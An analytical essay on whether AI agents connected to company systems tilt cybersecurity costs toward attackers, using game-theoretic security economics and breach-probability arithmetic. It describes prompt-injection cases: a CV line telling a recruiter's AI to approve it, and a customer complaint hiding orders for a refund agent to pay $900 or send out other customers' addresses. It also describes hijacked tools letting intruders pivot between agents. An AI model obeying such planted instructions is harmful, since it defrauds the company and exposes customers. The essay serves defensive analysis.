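# Do AI agents in company software make attack cheaper than defense?

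## The argument that company AI agents favor attackers

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools and accounts. It is built around a large language model, which continues whatever text it receives. Other software turns some of the model's output into actions, such as searching a database or making a payment. Companies are connecting agents to their email, code, databases and business applications, and attackers have begun to use agents too. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of American experts, forecasts that advances in AI will probably help attackers in the near term and may help defenders later if investment in defense is sustained. The argument that agents favor attackers rests on a few claims about how intrusions work and what they cost.

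### An agent at work

A retailer might use an agent to answer customer email. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software passes the message to the model along with the company's standing instructions, and the model outputs a request to search the order database for this customer. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request for a $40 refund. The payment system issues the refund, and the agent sends a reply. Salesforce, which sells such agents, says they can issue refunds, reset passwords and change shipping details without an employee's involvement, depending on the permissions a company grants.

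To do this the agent must be able to read a mailbox, search customer records, order payments and send mail. It gets that access through non-human identities, which are accounts, keys or tokens that software uses to log in to other software. A token is like a limited pass that one service issues and the agent shows with each request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the existing standards for issuing such passes and asks industry how well they suit agents. One of its open questions concerns least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the access its task requires. Nobody can fully list in advance what an agent will need to do, as a programmer can for an ordinary billing program, so companies are tempted to grant agents too much access. The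 Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox in the company.

### How an intrusion proceeds

In most intrusions, the intruder gets into one system, gains wider access to it, moves to others, and then steals data or extorts money. Getting in often depends on a flaw, a mistake in software or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, usually code. A patch is the software maker's fix, and it protects only the machines where someone has installed it.

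The theft from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 shows how much can depend on that last step. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), the makers of a common web component announced a serious flaw on March 6. Equifax staff patched their systems within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Intruders came in through it on May 13. By the time the company noticed the odd traffic and shut the application down on July 30, the intruders had taken records on about 148 million Americans. The WannaCry attack came the same year, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. It encrypted the files on a computer, demanded a ransom and spread by itself to other machines.

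Agents give attackers a way in that doesn't require an ordinary software flaw. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent acts on them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. A language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two apart, so David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem completely.

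At the retailer, a complaint about a kettle could carry hidden text telling the agent to pay $900 to a stranger's card or to send out other customers' addresses. The outsider would need no password and could skip much of the work of gaining wider access, because the agent already has that access. David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own, a simple rule he takes from an online exchange between two software developers. Under that rule, the retailer's agent could look up the sender's order but not anyone else's, and a refund would need a separate check. The company loses some of the automation it bought the agent for.

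Agents can also make it easier for an intruder to move between systems. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company adds an outside scheduling tool to its customer-support agent without reviewing the tool's privileges. An intruder takes over the tool. Because the agent checked permissions only at start-up, the intruder can use the agent's account functions and then move on to the neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

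### Measuring an advantage

Expected loss is the yearly probability of a breach multiplied by what the breach would cost. A company with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $5 million breach has an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

The offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing one. The term comes from the study of war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds that writers on computer security apply it to spending, damage, the stability of relations between states and difficulty, and doubts that one definition could cover them all. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), prefers to compare each side's benefits minus its costs, and thinks the comparison makes sense only for a particular operation between particular adversaries. A result about theft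 from retailers may not hold for sabotage of power stations, where an attacker must also understand the machinery.

Cost asymmetry puts the balance into dollars. It is the extra amount defenders must spend to hold expected loss steady when attackers spend one more dollar. Above one dollar it favors attackers. Write L(A, D) for the expected loss when attackers spend A and defenders spend D. Then

cost asymmetry = −(∂L/∂A) ÷ (∂L/∂D).

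The numerator is the expected loss added when the attacker spends one more dollar. The denominator, with its minus sign, is the expected loss removed when the defender spends one more dollar. If the attacker's dollar adds 60 cents of expected loss and the defender's removes 20 cents, the defender must spend three dollars to offset each additional dollar the attacker spends.

The ratio concerns the next dollar each side spends, so total budgets do not settle the question, even though defenders as a whole surely outspend attackers. Murphy and Stone cite a projection of $213 billion for worldwide security spending in 2025. The ratio is hard to observe directly because criminals do not publish their spending, and Lohn mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. Most of the available evidence on cost asymmetry is therefore indirect.

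### Cheaper attempts and successful attacks

The cost of one attempt, the number of successful attacks, and society's total spending on defense and losses can move in different directions, but discussions of AI and security often treat them as one. In an example with invented figures, a gang sends fraudulent emails to steal passwords, and its skilled staff then use the passwords to break in and extort money. The staff can pursue 12 break-ins a year, a quarter of which end in a successful extortion. AI then cuts the cost of an email by 99 percent.

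| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one email | $1 | 1 cent |
| Emails sent in a year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Passwords stolen | 50 | 1,000 |
| Break-ins the staff can pursue | 12 | 12 |
| Successful extortions | 3 | 3 |
| Victims' losses | $3 million | $3 million |
| All companies' spending on defense | $5 million | $7 million |
| Total bill | $8 million | $10 million |

The cost of an attempt falls sharply, but the number of successful attacks stays the same, only because the gang is short of staff. Companies still spend more, because they buy better filters to handle the extra email. If agents could also do the skilled work, at the same success rate, 1,000 passwords would lead to 250 extortions.

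The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives further reasons why cheaper attempts may bring few extra victims. Targets get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Each attempt may also alert a defender, who can then block the same trick everywhere. Some gangs hold back for fear of the police. The institute expects AI to matter most once it can do all the slow and expensive steps of an attack, as in the 250-extortion version of the example.

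Attackers' earnings are also a poor guide to their victims' losses. WannaCry brought in about $250,000 in ransom but caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone.

### The four premises

The argument for an attacker advantage runs as follows.

1. Each agent that a company connects to its systems adds a way in or widens what an intruder can reach.
2. A company is only as secure as its least defended point.
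3. AI makes attempts cheap enough that many more targets pay.
4. Defenders' costs do not fall as fast as attackers' costs.

These premises imply that the balance shifts toward attackers. More agents mean more points to defend, and a failure at any one of them can undo the defense of the rest. Because attempts cost little, somebody will make them, and defenders cannot restore the lost security at a similarly reduced cost. The agents that companies install come into the argument in premise 1. Premises 3 and 4 could both be true even if no company had installed any.

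The Australian Signals Directorate holds that every component of an agent system widens the attack surface, meaning the set of places where an outsider can try to get in. It also describes a company that gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts. An intruder who takes over one minor tool connected to that agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent. The directorate recommends isolation and least privilege. If companies could keep an intruder who captured an agent from reaching anything new, that would count against the premise that agents give attackers more ways in or more within reach. So would finding that similar companies with and without agents suffered intrusions equally often. Some agents also replace less secure arrangements, such as a password shared around an office.

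**The least defended point.** The National Academies describe computer security as lopsided because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender must cover every system. The forgotten application at Equifax is an example. The economist Hal Varian treats this as one of three cases. In the other two, security depends on everyone's combined effort or on the best single effort. Lohn argues, however, that an intruder may have to get past a firewall, then antivirus software, then a system that watches for unusual behavior, and that a mistake at any of them can end the attack. Premise 2 would be weaker if records showed that most intrusions through weak points fail before they reach anything valuable, or if there were evidence that extra protection elsewhere in a company lowers its losses while the weakest point stays as weak as before.

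**More companies become worth attacking.** Murphy and Stone argue that poorly defended companies have survived largely because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. They quote a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of a password. If a thief expects to make $200 on average from attacking such a company, an attempt is worthwhile at $50 but not at $1,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that agents don't need to be expert hackers for this to work, because they can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. If the argument is right, small and obscure organizations should make up a growing share of victims. It would count against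 the argument if attack costs fell without that change, or if one slow human step still limited how many attacks a gang could finish.

**Defenders' costs.** The National Academies observe that AI can shorten an attacker's research and preparation, whereas checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches involve several teams and can break things if done carelessly. The Golden Gate Institute cites the widespread outages caused by an update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. An attacker whose new tool fails can try again. However, the institute also notes that software makers can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, which gives them a head start over attackers. Premise 4 would be weakened if companies sped up patching as much as attackers speed up their exploits, or if the cost of stopping a given attack fell as steeply as the cost of mounting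 it.

The conclusion depends on this comparison, since the first three premises could all be true and defenders could still have the advantage if their costs fell faster. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports one attempt to observe it, a contest in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. When a defense counted only if it kept the service running, the agents' success at defending did not differ significantly from their success at breaking in. This is the right kind of evidence, but failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two rates are equal. *Cybersecurity AI* calls for later tests to add staged patching and conflicts between software versions, which cause the delays to which premise 4 attributes much of the defenders' cost.

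## Weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot defense

Whether a company is only as secure as its least defended point depends on how its defenders' efforts combine. Economists first studied this question for public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Anderson's *Security Engineering* retells the economist Jack Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, an imaginary island where each family maintains its own stretch of the flood wall, so whether the island floods depends on the laziest family. Hirshleifer compared the island with a city under missile attack, where the best defensive shot can save everyone. Sheremeta's *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (2010) credits him with coining "weakest-link" for the island's problem in 1983. Anderson and Moore's 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, adds the war of attrition,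 in which defense depends on the sum of all the citizens' efforts.

### Varian's model

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these cases to computer systems. A party is a person, team or company that chooses how much to spend on security. Party i chooses an effort x_i, which costs it c_i per unit, and gains v_i if the system holds. The system holds with probability P(F), where F combines the efforts of all the parties. More effort always raises P, but each additional unit raises it by less than the one before. Party i's expected payoff is

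v_i P(F) − c_i x_i.

With two parties, F is x1 + x2 in total-effort defense, the smaller of x1 and x2 in weakest-link defense, and the larger of them in best-shot defense.

A party with nobody to rely on would add effort until the gain from the last unit equaled its cost. This happens when v_i P′(x) = c_i, where P′(x) is the extra probability from one more unit of effort. The resulting stand-alone effort depends on the party's ratio of gain to cost, v_i/c_i.

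If P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), one unit of effort gives the system a 63 percent chance of holding and two units give it 86 percent. Effort costs both parties 1 per unit. Party 1 gains 10 if the system holds, and party 2 gains 4. Since P′(x) = e^(−x), the stand-alone effort is ln(v_i/c_i), or ln 10 = 2.30 for party 1 and ln 4 = 1.39 for party 2. The system would hold 90 percent of the time if party 1 acted alone and 75 percent of the time if party 2 did.

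For each rule, we can compare an equilibrium, where no party could do better by changing only its own effort, with the social optimum, where the parties' combined gains minus their combined costs are largest.

Under total effort, each party adds effort only until the total reaches the level it would choose alone. For party 1, that level is 2.30. Once party 1 has supplied it, another unit from party 2 would cost 1 and bring party 2 at most 0.4, so party 2 contributes nothing. The system holds 90 percent of the time, and party 1 supplies all the effort. The social optimum counts both parties' gains, so total effort X solves 14e^(−X) = 1, which gives X = ln 14 = 2.64 and 92.9 percent reliability. Free riding lowers the combined payoff only slightly, from 10.36 at the optimum to 10.30 in equilibrium.

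In the weakest-link case, effort beyond the other party's level achieves nothing, so each party matches the other, up to its own stand-alone level. Every common effort from 0 to 1.39 is an equilibrium, including zero, where neither party gains by starting alone. The best of these equilibria gives 75 percent reliability, because party 2 will go no higher and party 1 cannot make up the difference. Raising the common effort by one unit takes one unit from each party, or two in total, so the optimum solves 14e^(−x) = 2. Each party then exerts an effort of ln 7 = 1.95, and reliability is 85.7 percent. Compared with the best equilibrium, party 2's payoff would fall from 1.61 to 1.48, but party 1 would gain 0.51 and could compensate party 2.

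Even perfectly coordinated parties choose less reliability under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, because security costs more. The same is true of a single company that fully controls its defenses. If it has ten equally exposed points, it must spend ten units to raise the minimum by one. Each additional dollar spent on defense then prevents less expected loss, which shifts the relative cost in attackers' favor.

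Best shot has two equilibria in this example. Either party 1 supplies 2.30 and party 2 nothing, which gives 90 percent reliability, or party 2 supplies 1.39 and party 1 nothing, which gives 75 percent. Party 1 accepts the second because its effort would count only if it exceeded party 2's. Party 1 would gain 1.5 from raising reliability from 75 to 90 percent, but it would have to pay for all 2.30 units itself. Under total effort it could add just the missing 0.92. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the party that has the highest ratio of gain to cost doing the work, and so misses the second equilibrium. That equilibrium disappears only if party 2's gain falls below about 3.03, because party 2's effort is then too low for party 1 to accept. The optimum is for one party to supply 2.64, as under total effort.

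| | Equilibrium efforts (party 1, party 2) | Reliability in equilibrium | Reliability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.30, 0 | 90% | 92.9% |
| Weakest link | equal, anywhere from 0 to 1.39 | 0 to 75% | 85.7% |
| Best shot | 2.30, 0 or 0, 1.39 | 90% or 75% | 92.9% |

These results assume that both parties choose simultaneously. Suppose instead that party 1 must commit first under total effort. If it commits to zero, party 2 will supply 1.39 and party 1 will get a payoff of 7.5. Party 1 would get only 6.7 by doing the work itself, so it does nothing, and reliability falls from 90 to 75 percent. Varian advises letting the party with the lower ratio of gain to cost move first. Moving in turn helps in the weakest-link case because the first mover knows that the other will match its effort, so the two reach the best equilibrium. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot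 Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) reports that laboratory subjects behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules when they moved in turn. When they chose simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

Legal rules can also close the gap between equilibrium and optimum. Under total effort, a fine of 4 on party 1 whenever the system fails makes it act as if it had 14 at stake, and reliability rises to 92.9 percent. For weakest-link systems, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a party that fell short of a standard pays the other's losses after a failure. With the standard at 1.95 units, party 2 would rather meet it than risk the penalty. Anderson and Moore report that American banks generally had to refund disputed card transactions, while British banks generally avoided liability for cash-machine fraud by blaming the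 customer. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and so grew careless.

### More parties, and whom to hire

According to Varian, adding parties makes total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable, because the parties differ. Suppose each party gains 10 if the system holds, and its cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be any amount between 1 and 5. The party with the lowest cost does all the work under total effort, while the party with the highest cost sets the level of effort under weakest link. A larger group will usually have a lower minimum cost and a higher maximum cost than a small one.

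| Number of parties | Average reliability, total effort | Average reliability, weakest link (best equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | 86% | 54% |
| 19 | 88% | 52% |

If every party had the same cost, neither column would change as the group grew.

Anderson and Moore conclude from this that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. The most careless programmer can introduce the flaw that lets an intruder in, so writing correct software can be a weakest-link task, whereas testing may depend on everyone's combined effort. Anderson reports that by the early 2000s Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers, which is consistent with the advice, though Microsoft may have had other reasons. The advice also depends on companies paying and supervising their testers so that all of them work, which Varian's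 model leaves out. In his total-effort equilibrium, one tester works and the others make no effort, so a tenth tester helps only by being better than the first nine.

The result on numbers holds only if each party decides for itself, pays for its own effort and knows the others' costs. Newcomers must also come from the same pool as existing members and add no new places to attack, since those would raise the risk of a breach separately. The assumption that each party decides for itself matters most for AI agents. An agent does not choose a security budget, so a company that runs fifty agents under one security team has added no parties. If fifty departments each set up an agent and decide for themselves how carefully to do it, the weakest-link column becomes relevant.

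Varian's threat, like the sea around Anarchia, also does not target the weakest point. Varian adds a short sketch of an active attacker, in which the side with the lower ratio of cost to gain prevails, but the sketch has a mathematical problem. If the defender's effort has diminishing returns, the attacker's has increasing returns, so the attacker should make either no effort or the maximum effort, yet Varian's solution has it choosing an amount in between.

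Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, lets both sides decide how much to invest in each component. A component holds with probability

t^m ÷ (t^m + T^m),

where t is the defender's investment, T is the attacker's, and m measures how decisive a lead is. If the defender invests twice as much as the attacker and m is 1, the component holds two times in three. A system that needs both of two such components holds 44 percent of the time. A system that needs only one of them holds 89 percent of the time. In the first system, the attacker can shift its effort to whichever component it likes while the defender has to cover both. In the second, the defender has that freedom. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the symmetry another way: the defender's weakest-link problem is in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) the attacker's best-shot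 problem.

A defender who has to protect every component can still win. Hausken finds that if attacking is inefficient enough and a lead is decisive enough, the defender keeps the full value of the system and the attacker earns nothing. The premise about the least defended point could therefore be true of a company that is still cheap to defend. Cheaper attacks would make this outcome rarer. Layers of the kind Lohn described also help, because they strengthen a weak component. Attackers who work as a group can also free-ride on one another. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) model best-shot attackers against weakest-link defenders and find that, when the members of each group have equal stakes, only one attacker makes any effort.

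### Backups and the weakest target

A party in Varian's model can only try to prevent a failure. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, a paper from 2008, give it a second option, self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss and leaves its probability alone. Backups are the standard example. An attack arrives with probability p and costs an unprepared party L. Party i chooses a level of protection e_i and of self-insurance s_i, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs k. With M for the party's initial wealth, its expected payoff is

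M − pL(1 − s_i)(1 − H) − b e_i − k s_i.

The joint protection level, H, is the average, minimum or maximum of each member's own protection level, e. Protection can therefore help the whole group, but backups help only their owner.

Suppose an unprepared party's expected loss, pL, is $100,000 and full protection costs $20,000. In the total-effort game, one party's protection is worth $100,000 to the whole group, split equally among its members. Each member's share is $25,000 in a group of four, which covers the cost, but about $16,700 in a group of six, which does not. If backups are also too expensive, nobody in the larger group does anything. Varian's result looks like the opposite because he adds the efforts up, so one diligent party can protect any number of others. Grossklags and colleagues average them, so one party's effort protects each member less as the group grows. A sum suits people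 searching one shared program for flaws, while an average suits a network whose machines an intruder must capture one at a time.

In the weakest-link game, if everyone protects at the same level e, each party bears $100,000 × (1 − e) in expected loss plus $20,000 × e in protection costs. This total is less than the $40,000 price of backups only when e is above 75 percent. If the lowest level drops below that, everyone abandons protection and keeps backups. This makes large groups fragile. If each of 100 parties has a 1 percent chance of neglecting its protection altogether, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

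In the best-shot game, it is stable for one party to protect itself while the rest free ride, as in the example from Varian's model. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that the game has no equilibrium with protection, because as soon as one party protects itself the others stop, and if nobody does, everyone wants to start. Their conclusion holds only if all the parties have to act alike. The hard part is settling which party will protect itself, and they say that coordination, for instance through side payments, could help a small group.

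The paper also introduces the weakest-target game, in which the attacker hits the least protected party and leaves everyone else unharmed. This could describe a spammer who needs some hijacked computers and does not care whose. Anderson mentions spammers who guess just enough weak passwords to replenish their stock of email accounts. Each party wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one. That pushes effort up until someone would rather give up on protection and rely on backups, at which point the others can relax again. No fixed set of choices is stable, so in equilibrium the parties randomize. When protection costs more than backups, each party relies on backups alone with probability

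1 − (k/pL)^(1/(N − 1)).

Suppose an attacker targets only the least protected party, and backups cost 40 percent of the expected loss. In equilibrium, the chance that a party relies on backups is 60 percent with two parties, 20 percent with five and 2 percent with fifty. In a big group, most parties go without backups and gamble that somebody else will be the victim. In a variant of the model, protection also lowers the chance that an attack on the weakest party succeeds. If protection costs no more than backups in this variant, everyone protecting fully is an equilibrium.

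Parties in the weakest-target game mostly spend too much. If they coordinated, they would leave one party exposed with good backups, or set up a honeypot (a decoy computer meant to attract intruders), and the others would need only a token effort. Without coordination, each spends money to divert the attacker to another party, and the number of attacks does not fall. Rising security budgets may therefore be a poor measure of how secure companies are as a whole. This assumes that the attacker stops at the weakest target, which depends on how much it would gain from attacking the next one.

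Grossklags and colleagues assume that the parties are identical and fully rational, that costs rise in proportion to effort, and that everyone chooses at the same time. The results therefore show which incentives each kind of system creates, but they don't predict how much any real company will spend.

### Defensive tasks in a company that runs agents

Granting permissions is closest to a weakest-link task when the agents can reach one another. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of a connection between two computers, which is only as secure as the less secure end. A connection between an agent and an outside tool it trusts is similar. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, one over-privileged tool was enough to defeat the precautions taken elsewhere. Unlike Varian's independent parties, a company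 can impose a minimum standard on every department, which works like the negligence rule.

The weakest-link comparison fails where agents are well isolated. If an intruder who captures the marketing department's agent can read only marketing's files, the careful departments stay safe, and the weakest-target game is the better description. Likewise, a carelessly configured agent that can read only the cafeteria menu does not determine how safe the payroll is. One version of the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) assumes a situation worse than the weakest link, in which each additional entry point is harder to defend than the last because the attacker can concentrate its effort and the defender cannot. That assumption may well fail for a company that isolates each new agent.

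Code review resembles best-shot defense, because one attentive reader is enough to catch a given flaw, but reviewers may then free ride on each other. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) shows that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable when the people in it rely on each other. Suppose a missed flaw is four times as bad for each reviewer as the effort of a careful review. A lone reviewer always reviews carefully. If several reviewers decide independently and behave alike, the equilibrium chance that nobody reviews carefully is 6 percent with two reviewers and 18 percent with five. A company can avoid this by making one named person responsible for each change.

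Software reviewers do not cut their effort in this way, but they may miss the same flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in what look like helpful fixes. Automated defenses in that research caught about 62 percent of the attempts, and attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending. Two independent checkers with that detection rate would let about 14 percent through. Two copies of the same checker could let through the full 38 percent, in which case the better of the two does no better than one alone. The thousandfold cost gap applies to one kind of attack and its defense, and it does not show how much another dollar spent on either side would change the expected loss.

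Searching for flaws fits the total-effort model best. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, every hour of searching by anyone reduces the number left for attackers. Anderson and Moore describe a dispute in which Eric Rescorla argued that in software with many hidden flaws, removing one barely affects an attacker's chance of finding another. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter then studied the unchanged core of an open-source operating system and found that the rate of newly disclosed flaws fell over six years. This is some evidence for the total-effort view in old, stable code. But companies that change their agents and connections every month add new flaws while removing old ones.

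A flood of plausible but wrong security reports reduces the total effort on defense, because it occupies people who would otherwise fix real flaws. A language model can produce such a report in seconds, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, while an expert may need hours or days to check it. Adding AI agents that look for flaws is therefore useful to the extent that somebody can verify what they find. Installing the fix is then a weakest-link task again, since missing one application can leave a company exposed, as happened at Equifax.

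When companies share threat data, a single good report can protect all of them. If one bank recognizes a new prompt injection and publishes the wording, the others can block it without doing the analysis themselves. For any one threat, this is best-shot defense, and each company is tempted to wait for another to do the work. Across many threats, sharing is more like total effort, because different companies see different attacks. Anderson and Moore summarize related work by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, who found that one party's precautions can discourage its neighbors from taking their own. Airlines, for example, may skip screening bags that come from a carrier they think is careful. In practice, threat sharing fits the best-shot model poorly, because a warning helps only the companies that act on it, and an attacker who can easily reword an injection may make the published version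 useless within a day.

Relying on one model supplier's safeguards also only partly resembles best-shot defense. The supplier knows its model better than any customer does, and one improvement protects everyone who uses the model, so it makes sense for the supplier to do most of the work. But in a true best-shot system, an intruder has to beat every party's defense. If customers stop building their own checks because the supplier has one, only the supplier's remains, and a trick that defeats it may work on all of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models such an attacker, who studies a design the defender has already committed to and operates where monitoring doesn't reach.

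Using several suppliers would help somewhat. In their follow-up paper, Grossklags and colleagues note that uniform software lets attackers repeat an attack with little extra effort, but also that some malicious programs already carried exploits for more than one operating system. Unless contracts or courts make a supplier pay for customers' losses, it will choose its effort as party 1 did before the fine, considering only its own gain. A customer can add a second defense that does not depend on the model. For instance, the retailer's payment system could refuse any refund above $100 that a person has not approved.

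## How breach risk and the best budget grow with the number of agents

A company that runs fifty agents under one security team counts as a single party in Varian's model, but an outsider still has fifty places to try. Suppose each agent carries a probability p of letting an intruder complete a breach during the year, and what happens at one agent has no bearing on the others. The company gets through the year only if every one of its n agents does, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one breach is therefore

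1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1 percent, an invented figure, the chance of a breach is 1 percent with ten agents, 4.9 percent with 50 and 39 percent with 500. A breach becomes more likely than not at 693 agents. For small numbers of agents, adding the risks gives nearly the right answer (50 times 0.1 percent is 5 percent), but the sum is a little too high because it counts a year with two breaches twice. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give an example of two threats that arrive with probabilities of 80 and 90 percent and each succeed one time in ten. The two risks add up to 17 percent, while the chance of at least one breach is 16.28 percent.

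In this formula every agent adds to the company's risk, whereas under Varian's weakest-link rule only the lowest effort matters. Suppose 49 agents each carry a risk of 0.1 percent and a carelessly configured one carries 1 percent. The company's total risk is 5.7 percent. Bringing the careless agent up to the standard of the rest lowers the total to 4.9 percent. Halving the risk at each of the other 49 instead lowers it to 3.4 percent, although under the weakest-link rule that work would achieve nothing. The careless agent would dominate only if its risk exceeded the combined risk of all the others, about 4.8 percent. Premise 2 therefore understates the problem for a company with many ordinary agents, because fixing the worst agent leaves the combined risk of the rest.

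The formula also assumes that each new agent attracts additional attempts. If a gang instead makes a fixed 20 attempts on a company each year, each with a 0.25 percent chance of success, the company's annual risk is 4.9 percent whether it has 50 agents or 500. In that case, more agents raise the risk only by giving the gang a better chance of finding an easy target. Risk grows with n when attackers can afford to try every agent they find, so premise 2 depends on premise 3, that attempts are cheap.

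### When agents fail together

Agents in one company may all run on the same model, or reach the company's data through the same connector, a piece of software that links them to other systems. In the extreme case, the only way into any of 500 agents is through a flaw in the connector they all use, and an intruder has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one each year. Each agent's risk is the same as before. A breach is now very rare, but it compromises all 500 agents at once. The last column below shows a case in between, where each agent has a 0.05 percent risk of its own and another 0.05 percent through the connector.

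| 500 agents | Independent | One shared connector | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach in a year | 39% | 0.1% | 22% |
| Expected number of compromised agents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A very bad year | 5 or more agents, 1 year in 5,900 | all 500, 1 year in 1,000 | all 500, 1 year in 2,000 |

The expected number of compromised agents is the same in every column because it depends only on each agent's risk. Hausken handles dependence by merging components that fail together into one larger component, until the remaining components are nearly independent. Five connectors serving 100 agents each would then count as five entry points, with a 0.5 percent chance of a breach that compromises at least 100 agents.

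Which arrangement is cheaper depends on how losses grow with the number of compromised agents. If a breach costs $5 million however many agents are compromised, mostly for investigators, lawyers and letters to customers, the expected loss is about $2 million a year with independent agents and $5,000 with the shared connector. But the loss might instead grow with the square of the number of compromised agents, from $1,000 for one to $250 million for all 500, if agents can cover for one another until too many are down. In that case, the expected annual loss is about $750 with independent agents and $250,000 with the connector.

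These comparisons assume that each agent's risk stays at 0.1 percent, but sharing a connector would probably change it. A connector that gives access to 500 agents is worth more to an attacker than any single agent, so attackers will work harder on it. But the company can also afford to spend far more on defending one connector than on defending each of 500 agents.

A compromised supplier is another shared failure. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose customers installed malicious code with its routine updates. He argues that comparing alerts across systems cannot stop that kind of spread and helps only against what the intruder does next.

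### Sharing alerts between agents

Comparing alerts is more useful when an intruder attacks agents separately. A security team of fixed size has less attention for each agent as the number grows, so p itself can rise with n. In Bono's model, a team that divides its capacity to process alerts equally among N agents gives each of them 1/N. If a fraction γ of what the team learns at one agent also helps it spot an intruder at any other, each agent's effective share is

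[1 + γ(N − 1)] ÷ N.

| Effective share of the team's capacity | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 agents | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| 500 agents | 0.2% | 10% | 100% |

When γ is 0.1, the share never falls below 10 percent, no matter how many agents the company adds, so a modest amount of sharing prevents most of the dilution.

Bono concludes that full sharing completely neutralizes the advantage attackers get from having more places to attack. He means that the number of places no longer affects how much an extra unit of effort by either side changes the breach probability. That probability still grows with the number of agents, as 1 − (1 − p)^n, and sharing only keeps p from rising too. He also treats γ as given and free, and measures effort by the intensity of AI use, so the model doesn't show a difference in dollar cost between attack and defense.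 If an attacker targets one agent with a simple attack, the team has nothing to compare. Bono expects good sharing to push attackers toward such attacks, which he thinks are less powerful.

### Four steps without an alarm

Suppose a theft takes four steps: getting in, gaining wider access, reaching the database and copying the data out. If each step has a 50 percent chance of going undetected, the intruder completes all four undetected about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4). At 90 percent per step, that rises to about 66 percent (0.9^4).

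A defender may have to guard every entrance, but an intruder who gets through one must then avoid every alarm, because the defender needs to catch only one step. Bianco calls this the attacker's dilemma in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, an essay for the security-software company Splunk.

Faster attacks weaken the argument, since catching a step helps only if the defender acts before the intruder has finished. Bianco writes that AI cuts the time defenders have from hours or days to minutes. Suppose the chance that a step escapes detection falls exponentially with the time the step takes. An intruder who works 6.6 times as fast raises the chance of escaping detection from 50 to 90 percent per step, and from 6 to 66 percent over the whole attack. A defender who also reacts 6.6 times as fast brings the overall chance back to 6 percent, because it depends only on the ratio of the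 two speeds.

If p was 0.1 percent when each step had a 50 percent chance of being detected, it rises to about 1 percent at the faster pace. A company with 50 agents then has a 41 percent risk of a breach, slightly more than a company with 500 agents had before.

Intruders can also try again. At 6 percent per attempt, 11 attempts give about even odds of at least one success if the defender learns nothing from the failures. Bianco points out that an attacker can tolerate an AI that fails 95 percent of the time, since another attempt costs almost nothing. But he also expects AI attackers to leave more traces than careful humans, behave more predictably and fall for decoys more easily. Both sets of claims are a practitioner's judgments, and his essay offers no measurements to support them. His employer sells detection software.

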